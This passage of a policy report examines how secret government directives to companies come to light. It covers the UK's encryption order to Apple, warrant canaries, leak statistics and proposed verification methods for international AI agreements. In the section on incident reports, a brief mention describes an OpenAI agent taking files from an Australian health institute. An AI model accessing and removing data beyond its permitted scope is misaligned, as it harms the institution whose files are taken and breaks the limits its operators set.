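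The company has to comply. Neither it nor its staff may disclose the notice's existence or contents without the Home Secretary's permission. The section of the Act that imposes this duty provides for civil proceedings, such as an injunction, although some press reports called disclosure a criminal offence. The government doesn't name recipients either. According to the code, criminals who learned which companies could help the police might switch to another provider.

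### The leak and the missing feature

The Washington Post revealed the notice on 7 February 2025, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *U.K. orders Apple to let it spy on users' encrypted accounts* (2025). Unnamed sources said the notice demanded a general ability to read encrypted material that any Apple user in the world had uploaded to the cloud. The sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption. Apple and the Home Office would not comment. Readers had to trust people they could not identify about what the order said, because the document itself has never become public.

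The demand concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage. By default, Apple holds the encryption keys to a customer's backups and photos and can hand over the data in response to a warrant. When a customer turns the setting on, the keys stay on the customer's devices and Apple cannot read the data.

Later that month, Apple stopped offering the setting in the UK. It explained on its support page that British customers would lose the option of end-to-end encryption for ten categories of data, and that the setting remained available everywhere else. Apple did not mention an order on the page. Withdrawing the feature in only one country suggested that the country's government was involved, but it could not prove that there was an order, since Apple might have been reacting to another law or to a threat.

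In 2024, after the Home Office had shown Apple a draft of the notice, the company warned Parliament that the Act could force it to "publicly withdraw critical security features from the UK market". Apple was free to make that general point, and the warning made the change a year later easier to interpret for anyone who remembered it.

Observers disagree about whether the withdrawal counts as compliance. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that Apple withdrew the setting rather than comply, while Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, thinks the withdrawal effectively was compliance. Both views are reasonable, because Apple can again read the data of British customers who don't have the setting, but the reported order covered customers everywhere. The withdrawal is incomplete even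 in Britain, because Apple can't switch the setting off for people who already use it. In November 2026 Apple had still not given them a deadline for switching it off themselves, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

### Washington steps in

*Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the first public judgment in the case, quotes a letter of 25 February 2025 from Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence. She told two members of Congress that she had not known about the matter before the press reports. The Post had reported that senior officials in the previous administration were tracking it, so she was apparently not told when the government changed. Two days after her letter, President Trump said in an interview, "We told them you can't do this."

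The United States had a data-sharing agreement with Britain to protect, and the first demand appeared to contradict its rule against either country intentionally targeting the other's citizens (Martin, 2026, *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*). The conflict isn't certain, because being able to read Americans' data is different from having a warrant to read a particular American's. An AI agreement could run into the same problem.

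On 19 August 2025, Gabbard wrote on X that Britain had agreed to drop its "mandate" for a back door into Americans' encrypted data. On 1 October, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, and other reports said it covered only British customers. Both accounts can be true, because Gabbard's post mentioned only American citizens. *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, dates the new order to July, so the month is uncertain.

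Outsiders could not tell the two notices apart by looking at Apple's product, because the setting was unavailable in Britain both before and after the change. But its continued absence was evidence against the most optimistic reading of Gabbard's post, that the government had dropped its demand entirely. Apple had said it hoped to offer the setting in Britain again, and it probably would have done so if the demand had been dropped.

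The duty of silence also let the British government choose which foreign officials Apple could tell about the dispute. Shortly before a tribunal hearing in September 2026, two members of Congress wrote that Britain had allowed the company to brief the US Vice President and Attorney General but had forbidden it to discuss the issue in more detail with Congress. The judges at that hearing quote the letter in their ruling (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026).

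### What the tribunal confirmed

Apple had challenged the first notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about state surveillance. On 5 March 2025 the Home Office asked the tribunal not to list the hearing publicly, because it wanted the existence of the claim kept secret. The judges, Singh and Johnson, refused, calling a hearing entirely in secret "a truly extraordinary step". The tribunal listed a hearing for 14 March on its website, giving a case number and the judges' names but not the parties.

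On 7 April, the judges made public that Apple was suing the Home Secretary over her power to issue technical capability notices. They added that readers should not take the judgment as indicating whether the press reports were accurate. Strictly, the tribunal had confirmed only that the case existed. Most readers would still have inferred that the Home Secretary had used the power against Apple or threatened to, because companies seldom sue over such a power otherwise.

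The parties then had to argue about an order that had not been officially confirmed. The tribunal planned to hear a parallel claim by two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, on "assumed facts", which it accepts only for the sake of argument. Privacy International complained in *Our case against UK Government's secret surveillance orders* that this sustained a "fiction". Computer Weekly reported that court documents described the order as covering several categories of iCloud data, but a description written for a hearing on assumed facts is not an official admission. In October 2025, the tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because of a "change in circumstances", without saying publicly what had changed. Apple sued again in July 2026.

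On 19 November 2026, the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a notice. It ruled that the government had not shown that confirming this would damage national security. This was a significant defeat for the government, because judges normally have to accept its assessment of such a risk unless that assessment is irrational or legally flawed. The judges said "anyone with even a passing interest" knew about the order, according to *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They also inferred that the government had authorised the briefings behind reports in The Times and the Financial Times. The same day, a government spokesperson acknowledged the notice and said it "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help investigators.

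The judges confirmed the order because so much had already leaked that confirmation would do little further harm. They would probably not have confirmed an order that had stayed secret. Martin adds that the government can withdraw or settle a case to avoid confirming anything. The notice's contents remain secret, and the hearing on whether it is lawful is due in the first half of 2027. Because the Act is public, outsiders can work out that the current notice, if it does date from September 2025, will lapse in September 2027 unless the Home Secretary renews it or adds requirements.

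### If Apple had complied quietly

If Apple had left the setting in place and changed its software to send itself a copy of each customer's keys, customers would still have seen that the setting was on. One of the Post's sources said that Apple would be barred from warning them that the setting no longer gave full protection. Journalists would have had no withdrawal to report, and the tribunal would have had no lawsuit to list.

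The leak might still have happened, since some of its sources were outside Apple. But Apple and the Home Office would have declined to comment, as they did, and the story would have rested on anonymous accounts. Security researchers might have found the change by examining the software on their own devices, although a company can disguise such a change as routine maintenance. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* argues that notices could require companies to send false security updates. Evidence might also have surfaced years later, if prosecutors had used data that Apple was supposed to be unable to read.

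Nobody outside the government can therefore say how many other companies have received such notices and complied. When the Post asked Google whether any government had sought a back door, a spokesman declined to say, but he stated that Google could not read Android's end-to-end encrypted backups "even with a legal order". Such a statement is useful because it describes the product, which researchers can partly test, rather than the orders a company has received.

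### Warrant canaries and transparency reports

Some companies try to get around gag duties with a warrant canary, a regular statement that they have received no secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. The legal theory is that a government may be able to forbid a company to disclose an order, but not force it to keep publishing a false denial.

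The American storage company rsync.net started the first commercial canary in 2006 and includes a recent news headline in each statement to prove its date. Another storage company, SpiderOak, introduced a version in 2014 that needed signatures from three people in different places every six months. An agency that wanted the statements to continue would have had to enlist all three signers.

Companies often put canaries in their transparency reports, which count government demands for customer data. In November 2013, Apple stated that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a US law that allowed secret demands for business records. The statement was missing from its next two reports, which covered July 2013 to June 2014. Some journalists suspected that Apple had received a secret order, while others thought this unlikely.

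A statement can disappear because a lawyer advises against it, someone redesigns the report or an employee forgets. When the communications company Silent Circle removed its canary in 2016, it called this a business decision, which may have been true. The clearest example of a canary working is that of the email provider Riseup, which did not update its canary that year because it had received sealed court warrants. Its later canary no longer said that it was under no gag orders, so readers could not use it to detect another gag order.

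Canaries also have an uncertain legal basis. Security researcher Moxie Marlinspike wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had asked expected deliberately letting a canary lapse to have the same consequences as openly announcing the order. American companies could argue that the First Amendment protects them from being forced to lie. In 2015, Australia prohibited canaries for one type of warrant by banning disclosure of the warrant's "existence or non-existence". The British Act mentions only existence, which seems to leave a company without a notice free to say so. If the company later received a notice and stopped saying this, a court might well treat its silence as disclosure.

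The counts in transparency reports are a poor guide to orders like the one Apple received. One notice could affect every customer but would add only one to the total, if the company were allowed to count it. A rise in the share of British requests that produced data might be a clue, but it would probably be too small to notice because most iPhone owners never turned on Advanced Data Protection.

### A canary at an AI developer

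An AI developer could state every quarter that no government had asked it, orally or in writing, to release, withhold or alter a model, or to stop a line of research. For OpenAI and Anthropic, this statement would already have been false in 2026, so readers could not infer a new request from its absence. A narrower statement could remain true for longer, such as that no official had asked the developer to skip or shorten a test described in its safety framework.

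Readers also learn more when a narrow statement disappears. A government could reasonably object to a canary about cryptography research, because its disappearance might alert attackers, but it would have a much weaker case against a canary about skipped safety tests.

An informal request may come with no legal duty of silence. In February 2024, the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network of that name, removed its canary and explained in a public note that a state authority had made a voluntary enquiry and required confidentiality. A developer that wants to please its government can instead leave its canary in place, or never publish one. If it leaves up a canary that is no longer true, it risks a later lawsuit from investors or customers.

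SpiderOak's system of several signatures would make a lie harder to organise, since the head of safety and an outside director would have to join in. The system would not help if an official telephoned only the chief executive, because the other two could then sign in good faith, just as some Soviet scientists could sincerely deny that they were working on an offensive programme.

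## How the directives came to light

All seven cases eventually became public, although a few took years. The table shows one directive from each case, using the rare-earth halt to represent the three Chinese trade disputes. The delay is the time between the instruction and the first public evidence of it.

| Directive | Form | Recipients | First public evidence | Delay | Official response | Later confirmation |
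|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's chip export guidance, 1986–87 | Spoken requests, quarterly forecasts | Chip producers and exporters | The announced US-Japan deal, which called for price monitoring | None | "Mere watching" | Japan's own position paper, cited by the GATT panel in 1988 |
| China's rare-earth halt, 2010 | Spoken, according to one executive | Exporters (32 had licences) | Traders' accounts in the press | Two days | Denial | None from China |
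| Soviet biological weapons, from 1971 | Secret written decrees | 40 to 50 facilities | Newspaper report of the Sverdlovsk outbreak | Eight years | Blamed infected meat | President Yeltsin, 1992 |
| Chinese censorship instructions | Written and spoken | Many editors and platforms | Leaks from recipients | Days to years | General rules published, instructions not | Matching leaked documents |
| China's H20 chip notices, 2025 | Unpublished notices | A range of companies | Unnamed sources in the press | Several weeks | No confirmation | Nvidia's accounts, a year later |
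| US pause in cryptography research, 2026 | Private request | Two or three companies | Leaked instruction to OpenAI staff | One to two months, perhaps more | No comment from the NSA | Partial, from OpenAI's chief executive |
| UK order to Apple, 2025 | Secret formal order | One company | Unnamed sources in the press | About a month | No comment | Tribunal and government, 21 months after the leak |

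The number of recipients does not explain how long the directives took to become public. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and stayed out of the newspapers for eight years, while an order to a single company leaked in about a month.

### What each kind of evidence revealed

Insiders supplied most of what outsiders know about the content of the instructions, which is consistent with research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined the reported frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission. People with access to the information were more likely to reveal it. Access probably matters even more for a spoken directive, because outsiders have no document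 to read.

Insiders can report wrongdoing quickly, but they do not always tell outsiders first. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known whistleblowers, at least 90% of whom worked for the organisation they exposed. At least two-thirds made a first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation. Where the wrongdoing was continuous and its end date is known, it typically lasted about three years.

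A company that is free to speak can disclose a directive sooner than a leak would. Anthropic announced the Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 on the day it arrived. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, but a US official confirmed by the next day that the department had sent it (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)). Reuters saw a copy the following Monday. The letter's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). By the end of June, lawyers were advising clients on the letter's scope, which included transfers within a country as well as exports (Mayer Brown's *Commerce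 Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). In July, a senior export-control official told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review (S&P Global (2026)).

No comparable record exists for the cryptography request, although the same government made it to some of the same companies. Unlike an informal request, a formal order needs a text, a signature and an official who can be summoned to a hearing. Companies do sometimes disclose informal directives. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said publicly in June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, although a staff memo had already leaked by then.

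Product changes, shipping delays and trade statistics showed the effects of directives but not what officials had said. Apple's withdrawal of a security setting was visible at once, and the collapse of Lithuanian exports appeared in monthly customs data. Ships waiting off Chinese ports gave an earlier signal than the trade figures.

Official texts are harder to classify. Japan's position paper revealed what the ministry had done, because Japan wanted credit for it, while the People's Daily revealed changes in priorities but not the instructions behind them. Courts and trade panels gave the most authoritative accounts, but these came last. No court provided the first evidence in any of the seven cases.

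Outsiders usually learned of a directive only after it had taken effect. The exceptions were the leak about GPT-5.6, which came a day before the restricted release, Apple's warning to Parliament a year before it withdrew its setting, and the front page of the People's Daily, which sometimes shifted months before a major policy. Learning late can still be useful if the directive is a continuing one, such as a trade halt, but it is of little use if the directive was to release a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably recall a model once people have copied it.

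### Illustration: how many recipients can keep a secret

Suppose that each recipient of an order has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, and that recipients act independently. With N recipients, the chance that at least one of them reveals it within a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^N

This comes to about 64% for 50 recipients and about 10% for 5. If the rates stayed constant, it would take about eight months for half of all orders to 50 recipients to come out, and almost seven years for half of those to 5 recipients.

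The 2% is invented, and research on real secrets suggests much lower figures for individuals. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) estimated them from three exposed scandals, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out. The NSA's internet surveillance, which involved 30,000 staff and stayed secret for six years, gave a chance of about 4 in a million per year that any one person would expose it. The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated, gave a similar figure. Faulty forensic work at the FBI, which involved 500 staff and stayed secret for six years, gave about 245 in a million.

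These figures fit the illustration more easily if each recipient is a company. At the FBI rate, a company with about 80 informed employees would have a 2% chance of leaking in a year. If only the chief executive knew, the chance would be about 1 in 4,000.

Grimes explains why his estimates are rough. He counted the NSA's entire staff, most of whom would not have known about the programme. If only 300 had known, the rate per person would be a hundred times higher. He also used only scandals that came out, which could instead make secrets seem more likely to leak than they are. He later corrected the equations, but the results for groups of constant size did not change.

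The Soviet programme is a useful check on the model. If 65,000 people had known its purpose, the chance of exposure between the 1971 decree and Pasechnik's defection in 1989 would be about 99%, even at Grimes's lowest rate. But most of the staff did not know it. If 5,000 did, the chance falls to about 31%, and 18 years without a high-level defector would not be surprising. The chance of exposure depends on how many people understand the secret, which is often far fewer than the number working on it.

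A leak also has to reach someone who understands it. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that security officers on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, investigated more than 1,500 leaks, most of them apparently inadvertent. In 1943 several clergymen in the American South preached about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college. The public still learned about the bomb only when the United States used it.

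### Illustration: how far two signals go

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a government has issued a certain directive. A signal then appears, such as a cancelled order, that is four times likelier if the directive exists than if it does not. The calculation is simplest in odds:

1. The starting odds are 1 to 9.
2. The first signal multiplies them by four, to 4 to 9. The probability is now 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%.
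3. A second, independent signal of the same strength makes the odds 16 to 9, or 64%.

One fairly strong signal therefore leaves the directive less likely than not to exist. The second signal has this much effect only if it is independent, meaning that the first signal doesn't make the second more likely for some reason other than the directive.

Press reports often fail this condition. If two newspapers rely on the same official, both reports will be wrong if the official is wrong, so the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 31%. If the second newspaper did some of its own checking, its report might be 1.5 times as likely if the directive is real as if it is not, which would raise the probability to 40%.

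Reports of the cryptography request multiplied quickly, and some repeated others. Faisal was relaying the New York Times, and interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reproduced the text of the Axios article on a discussion site. The wording also became stronger in places. The Times had reported that the agency "asked" the laboratories to pause, but the headline of Wheatley (2026) was *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. An analyst who counted each article as separate confirmation would have been far too confident. The Times, Axios and Reuters all did their own reporting, but they did not name their sources, so readers cannot rule out that some of the same people spoke to all three.

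Sources can overlap even within one article. Reuters cited three people for each of China's two instructions about the H200 in January 2026, but two of them described both instructions, so the report relied on four people, not six.

Different kinds of evidence are usually more independent than two news reports. Nvidia's accounts would have shown weak sales whether or not anyone had spoken to a reporter. But different kinds of evidence can still share a cause. Tighter American export rules could both reduce Chinese orders and start rumours in Beijing about a ban, so an analyst who saw both might wrongly infer a directive.

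### The directives nobody found

The table can include only directives that came to light. It therefore cannot show how often directives are discovered, and it makes discovery look more common than it is.

Economists have the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices. Many studies assume that the authorities have a 15% chance of catching a cartel each year. Harrington and Wei show in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us* that this is a misreading. The data on discovered cartels show how quickly cartels end, whether because someone caught them or because they collapsed by themselves. Harrington and Wei put the combined chance at 17% a year. That figure would fit equally well if cartels never collapsed and the authorities caught every one, or if the yearly chance of discovery were 1% and nearly all cartels collapsed unnoticed. In the second case,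 the authorities would find only about one in twenty.

It is easier to estimate how long cartels last. Convicted American cartels lasted 5.8 years on average, and Harrington told Knowledge at Wharton that the average for all cartels, including undiscovered ones, is probably between 5.2 and 6.8 years.

Informal directives may be even more likely than cartels to end unnoticed. An official can withdraw a request in a week, once it has served its purpose. If the secrecy lasts that long, it has worked, even if a historian finds the request later. This may have happened with the unnamed AI models that, according to VandeHei, the US administration rejected or pulled back.

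The record also understates delays. A directive from 2025 that takes ten years to surface will not appear in it until 2035. The chip, cryptography and Apple instructions all surfaced within a few months, compared with eight years for the Soviet programme, but this is not evidence that secrets now leak faster, because the slow leaks from the 2020s have not happened yet.

A sudden rise in scrutiny can help show how much normally stays hidden. After the Enron accounting scandal broke in late 2001, other clients of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had to find new auditors and faced suspicious investors and journalists. Comparing the frauds found at these companies with those found at others suggests that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The true share may be even lower, because the extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds.

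The directives that leaked from the Hangzhou office of China's internet regulator could support a similar estimate. The share of them that China Digital Times had obtained independently would roughly measure how often such directives leak in ordinary times, at least in Hangzhou.

### Counting unpublished Chinese documents

Outsiders can sometimes count what a government has withheld. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, numbers its policy documents in sequence, so a gap in the published numbers reveals a document that the public cannot read. There may also be documents after the last published number. To allow for these, analysts borrow a method that the Allies used to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. If k documents are visible and the highest number is m, the estimated total is:

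m + m ÷ k − 1

If the government published 20 documents from one year and the highest was numbered 42, the estimated total would be about 43, so the government would have published a little under half.

By such counts, the State Council published 88% of the documents in its most authoritative series in 2018 but only 54.5% in 2022. Documents about daily life, such as education and the environment, are the most likely to be published, while documents about science and technology are among the more likely to be kept secret. Beijing never released its five-year plan for science, technology and innovation for 2021 to 2025. Outsiders know it exists because local governments refer to it in their own documents.

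Meetings can also go unreported. In September 2025 a Communist Party institute disclosed that the party's top reform commission had met seven times since October 2022, although only six meetings were publicly known (Trivium China (2025)). In the previous five years the commission had met 29 times, two more than had been announced.

A fall in the number of published AI policy documents may mean that officials are publishing less, not that they are doing less. A document's disappearance from a website is also weak evidence that a policy has been reversed. In a sample of more than 4,000 links saved in 2021, about a fifth had stopped working by October 2023, but officials had deliberately removed only about 2%. Most of the other broken links resulted from technical problems or website redesigns.

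Missing serial numbers are most informative about written policy, because a telephone call to an AI company has no serial number and later documents may never mention it.

### Open and closed states

Outsiders can learn about informal directives much more easily in some states than in others. American reporters could publish several accounts of the NSA's request within a week, and senators could demand answers about the June order. Leaks about Chinese censorship reached the public largely through foreign organisations. China is also closing off other sources of information. The research institute MERICS describes a decline in what the government publishes and new restrictions aimed at foreign readers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the authorities have raided foreign consulting and due diligence firms.

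Staff who can change jobs or leave the country are also more likely to talk. A former Weibo employee leaked the company's censorship logs, whereas Soviet weapons scientists could rarely travel. Talking is risky even in open countries. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker, and 73% of the cases were American. One of the lists they sampled came from an organisation in Washington, so the 73% figure does not show that Americans leak more. The risks are greater in a closed state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes asylum guarantees for whistleblowers and reporting channels "robust to intense state surveillance".

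Foreign suppliers partly offset these differences. China's chip guidance showed up in the accounts of an American company that Beijing could not silence. An American request to stop a line of research left no such evidence abroad, so in this respect China's directive was easier to detect, even though China is the more closed state.

Because of this asymmetry, a year without news of a breach is more reassuring about the open state than about the closed one. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of having secretly ordered a breach. As in the illustration with 50 and 5 recipients, a breach has a 64% chance of coming out within a year in the open state and a 10% chance in the closed one. If a year passes with no news, the probability of a breach falls to about 4% for the open state but only to about 9% for the closed one, even though the closed state may be keeping its promise just as faithfully.

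When breaches occur, the open state looks worse. If each state issued ten improper directives, outsiders would hear of about six in the open state and one in the closed state. A rival comparing press reports would conclude that the open state cheats more. The open state's officials might then object to an agreement that lets the other side rely on their country's press for inspection, and they can respond by telling fewer people about such directives. The NSA's proposal to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work would have that effect, whatever its purpose.

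Closed states may not trust reports in an open press either. In the Apple case, British judges inferred that the government had authorised some of the newspaper briefings. A Chinese analyst who knows this could reasonably wonder whether a leak about an American research pause was also deliberate, and give it less weight than an American reader would.

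## What AI verification methods can detect

A verifier who can measure whether a state is keeping its commitment does not need to know what officials said in private. If two states agree not to train models above a certain size and one secretly orders a laboratory to break the limit, the training still has to run on chips. Inspectors who can account for the chips will find the breach without hearing about the order. They will also raise fewer false alarms, because they won't have to rely on clues such as a cancelled purchase or a late release to guess whether a directive exists.

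### The main technical proposals

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into checking declared computing and looking for undeclared computing. A company declares what it runs on its AI chips, and the verifier checks that the declaration is true and that the models have the required properties. The verifier also looks for hidden data centres and for unexplained activity in known ones. A company that followed an order to break the rules would have to either make a false declaration or use undeclared computing.

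Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three use hardware. Security features in chips could log what the chips do, network taps could compare the data passing between chips with the declared work, and sensors such as power meters could help estimate a data centre's total work. The other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance, and that several would cover each other's weaknesses. Their scheme applies only to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months.

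*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, relies more on physical access. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a slow link to the outside. The group could then send answers to a chatbot's users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors could check these limits without seeing any of the company's code.

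Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, look for a way to check computations without exposing secrets. A company won't show its models to a rival state, and the rival won't reveal its best tests in case the company prepares for them. Their solution is a neutral data centre that both sides build, inspect and guard:

1. Hardware in the company's own data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the code and data in use. The string does not reveal the data, but it would expose any later substitution.
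2. The company sends the encrypted code and data to the neutral data centre, which checks that they match the commitment.
3. The neutral data centre runs the verifier's secret tests on them.
4. Both sides learn the results, and neither sees the other's secrets.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices in the data centre's network. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, though they say the network version still has many open questions. New features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI computing.

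| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors counting chips | The most computing a declared site could do | Almost immediate, with permission to enter |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Simple to set up, but of uncertain effect |
| National intelligence | Undeclared sites, and sometimes the instructions themselves | In use now |
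| Power sensors, with re-running of declared work | Whether a site's declared work adds up | Needs trusted computers and better estimates |
| Network taps | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Needs new or adapted devices |
| Security features in chips | Detailed logs of what the chips did | Some exist, but a determined state could probably get around them |
| Neutral data centre | Whether a model or computation follows the rules | Needs design and construction |

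The proposals differ on how far to trust human sources. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. This disagreement matters a great deal for informal directives, because none of the hardware can record what an official says over the phone.

### A cap on training compute

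Suppose two states agree to train no model with more than 10^26 operations. The H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of this. In a day (86,400 seconds), 10,000 H100s would perform:

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^23 operations

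At that rate they would take about 290 days to reach the cap, and 100,000 chips would take 29 days.

Counting chips gives inspectors an upper limit on the computation a site could perform. Even at full theoretical speed, a site would need about 3,200 H100s to reach 10^26 operations within a year. Inspectors could therefore clear a smaller site by counting its chips, provided it wasn't training a model jointly with other sites. For larger sites, they would also need to know what the chips had been used for.

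Compute accounting could reveal unexplained chip use. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and the verifier checks it by re-running a sample of the work on trusted computers, then adds up the unexplained time. For example, 10,000 chips have 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified work explains 6.5 million of them, 700,000 are left over. At 40% utilisation, that is enough time for about 10^24 operations, or 1% of the cap. One such gap is harmless, but a hundred sites with the same gap would together have enough unexplained time in a month to train a forbidden model. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so they would apply the rules to small data centres too.

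Electricity use offers a cruder check. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a site's operations from its energy consumption, but warns that this may detect only large violations.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. With one of these tools, the agency looks for losses by comparing facilities' itemised lists of their nuclear material with its own measurements. An AI version would be a confidential inventory of the chips, servers and networking equipment in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand one.

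If an official told a laboratory to exceed the compute cap, the training would still use chip-hours, so compute accounting should detect the breach once the necessary equipment exists. It would not detect an instruction to make models more dangerous within the cap. For example, officials could privately encourage a laboratory to work on better algorithms, which can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing. This would not break any promise about compute.

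### Testing before release

A pledge to test models before release gives officials more ways to interfere. They might ask a laboratory to release a model before its tests are finished, to give an untested version to a favoured customer, or to accept a result it would normally reject.

A public release without the required tests would be the easiest of these to detect. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a secure part of the chip, which could confirm that the tested model has the same code and weights as the released one. A private release to one customer would be harder to detect because the verifier would have to know about every copy in use. Scher and Thiergart think strong security could keep a model's weights inside closely monitored data centres, but they call monitoring every copy difficult.

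None of these technical methods would reveal a private agreement to accept a worrying test result. A verifier could confirm the score and still not know whether the company had changed what it counted as safe. The score may also be a poor guide to the danger. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the institute's informal 2026 account of a report by Scher and Thiergart, who worked there, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

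Testing the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release. An official who asked a company to use an untested model more widely internally would not be breaking a pledge that covers only releases.

### A pause in research

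Compute accounting could verify a pause in large training runs. A pause in research on one subject, such as the cryptography pause that US officials requested, is much harder to verify because the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying a computation from measurements such as its power use will be difficult. A small team might also use too few chips to be covered by Baker and colleagues' scheme.

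In principle, the neutral data centre could search a company's records of how its researchers used AI models and report only whether they had worked on the forbidden subject. Harack and colleagues say that checking such exchanges needs more research. The company would also have to submit encrypted copies of the findings that the pause was meant to protect. The NSA would probably not allow this in the cryptography case.

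Interviews are probably the best method available today, since researchers would know whether their own projects had stopped, though not necessarily whether another team had continued.

### Incident reports

If a state has promised to report AI incidents and reports none, a verifier can't tell from silence alone whether it broke the promise or had nothing to report. Chip measurements might reveal some emergencies inside data centres, but Harack and colleagues consider even this unverifiable today, and only "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort. If an official asked a laboratory to keep an incident quiet, a verifier would probably have to rely on someone else noticing it. In the June 2026 case, for example, the Australian health institute whose files an OpenAI agent took could have reported the breach itself once it found out.

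The IAEA deals with incomplete declarations by comparing them with its own inspections and outside information. Its Open Source Information System database automatically collects news, scientific papers and other material on selected keywords twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec proposes a public version for AI that would cover model announcements, company disclosures and shipments of computing hardware. She rates its feasibility as high because researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies. She rates voluntary company reports, which could include incidents and misuse, as medium because they depend on companies' willingness to report.

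A database of published material would preserve a dated record of what laboratories used to disclose, which outsiders could use to notice when a company quietly ended a practice. The database wouldn't contain an unrecorded telephone call.

### Military use

Governments routinely keep military orders secret, so a verifier checking a promise about military AI could not expect to see them. Harack and colleagues consider rules on AI-enabled weapons verifiable to a "very limited" extent today and a "limited" one after five years of work. The devices move around, and states are unlikely to let rivals examine them closely. Harack and colleagues suggest research into portable data centres that inspectors could check before a military moved them to a secret location.

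Logs would not verify the November understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions. A log could show that an officer approved an attack, but not whether the officer considered the evidence or had been privately told to approve whatever the system recommended.

### Whistleblowers and interviews

Whistleblower programmes need little new technology, and governments have used them in other fields. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. In one case, three people received $83 million after revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day.

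This model is a poor fit for informal directives. A government request may break no law, and then there is no fine to pay a reward from. An employee may also not realise that the request is worth reporting. If a manager says that a test has been cancelled to save time, the employee would need to know that a pledge required the test. Baker and colleagues favour narrowly scoped, non-public whistleblowing, which should reduce the risk of leaking secrets. But a programme that covered only illegal training runs, for example, would miss many instructions that could undermine a pledge.

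Regular interviews would help because employees would not have to approach a verifier first. Wasil and colleagues suggest them as a remedy when a government or company stops staff from contacting a verifier. An interviewer could also ask employees about dropped tests and cancelled projects, then compare their answers. Baker and colleagues say the usefulness of interviews depends on how well those involved can lie. Interviews, like a canary with several signers, would fail if only the chief executive knew of the request.

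Wasil and colleagues propose combining interviews with audits of documents and records of training runs. An audit could find written traces of a spoken request, such as the instruction about cryptography that OpenAI's chief research officer gave staff.

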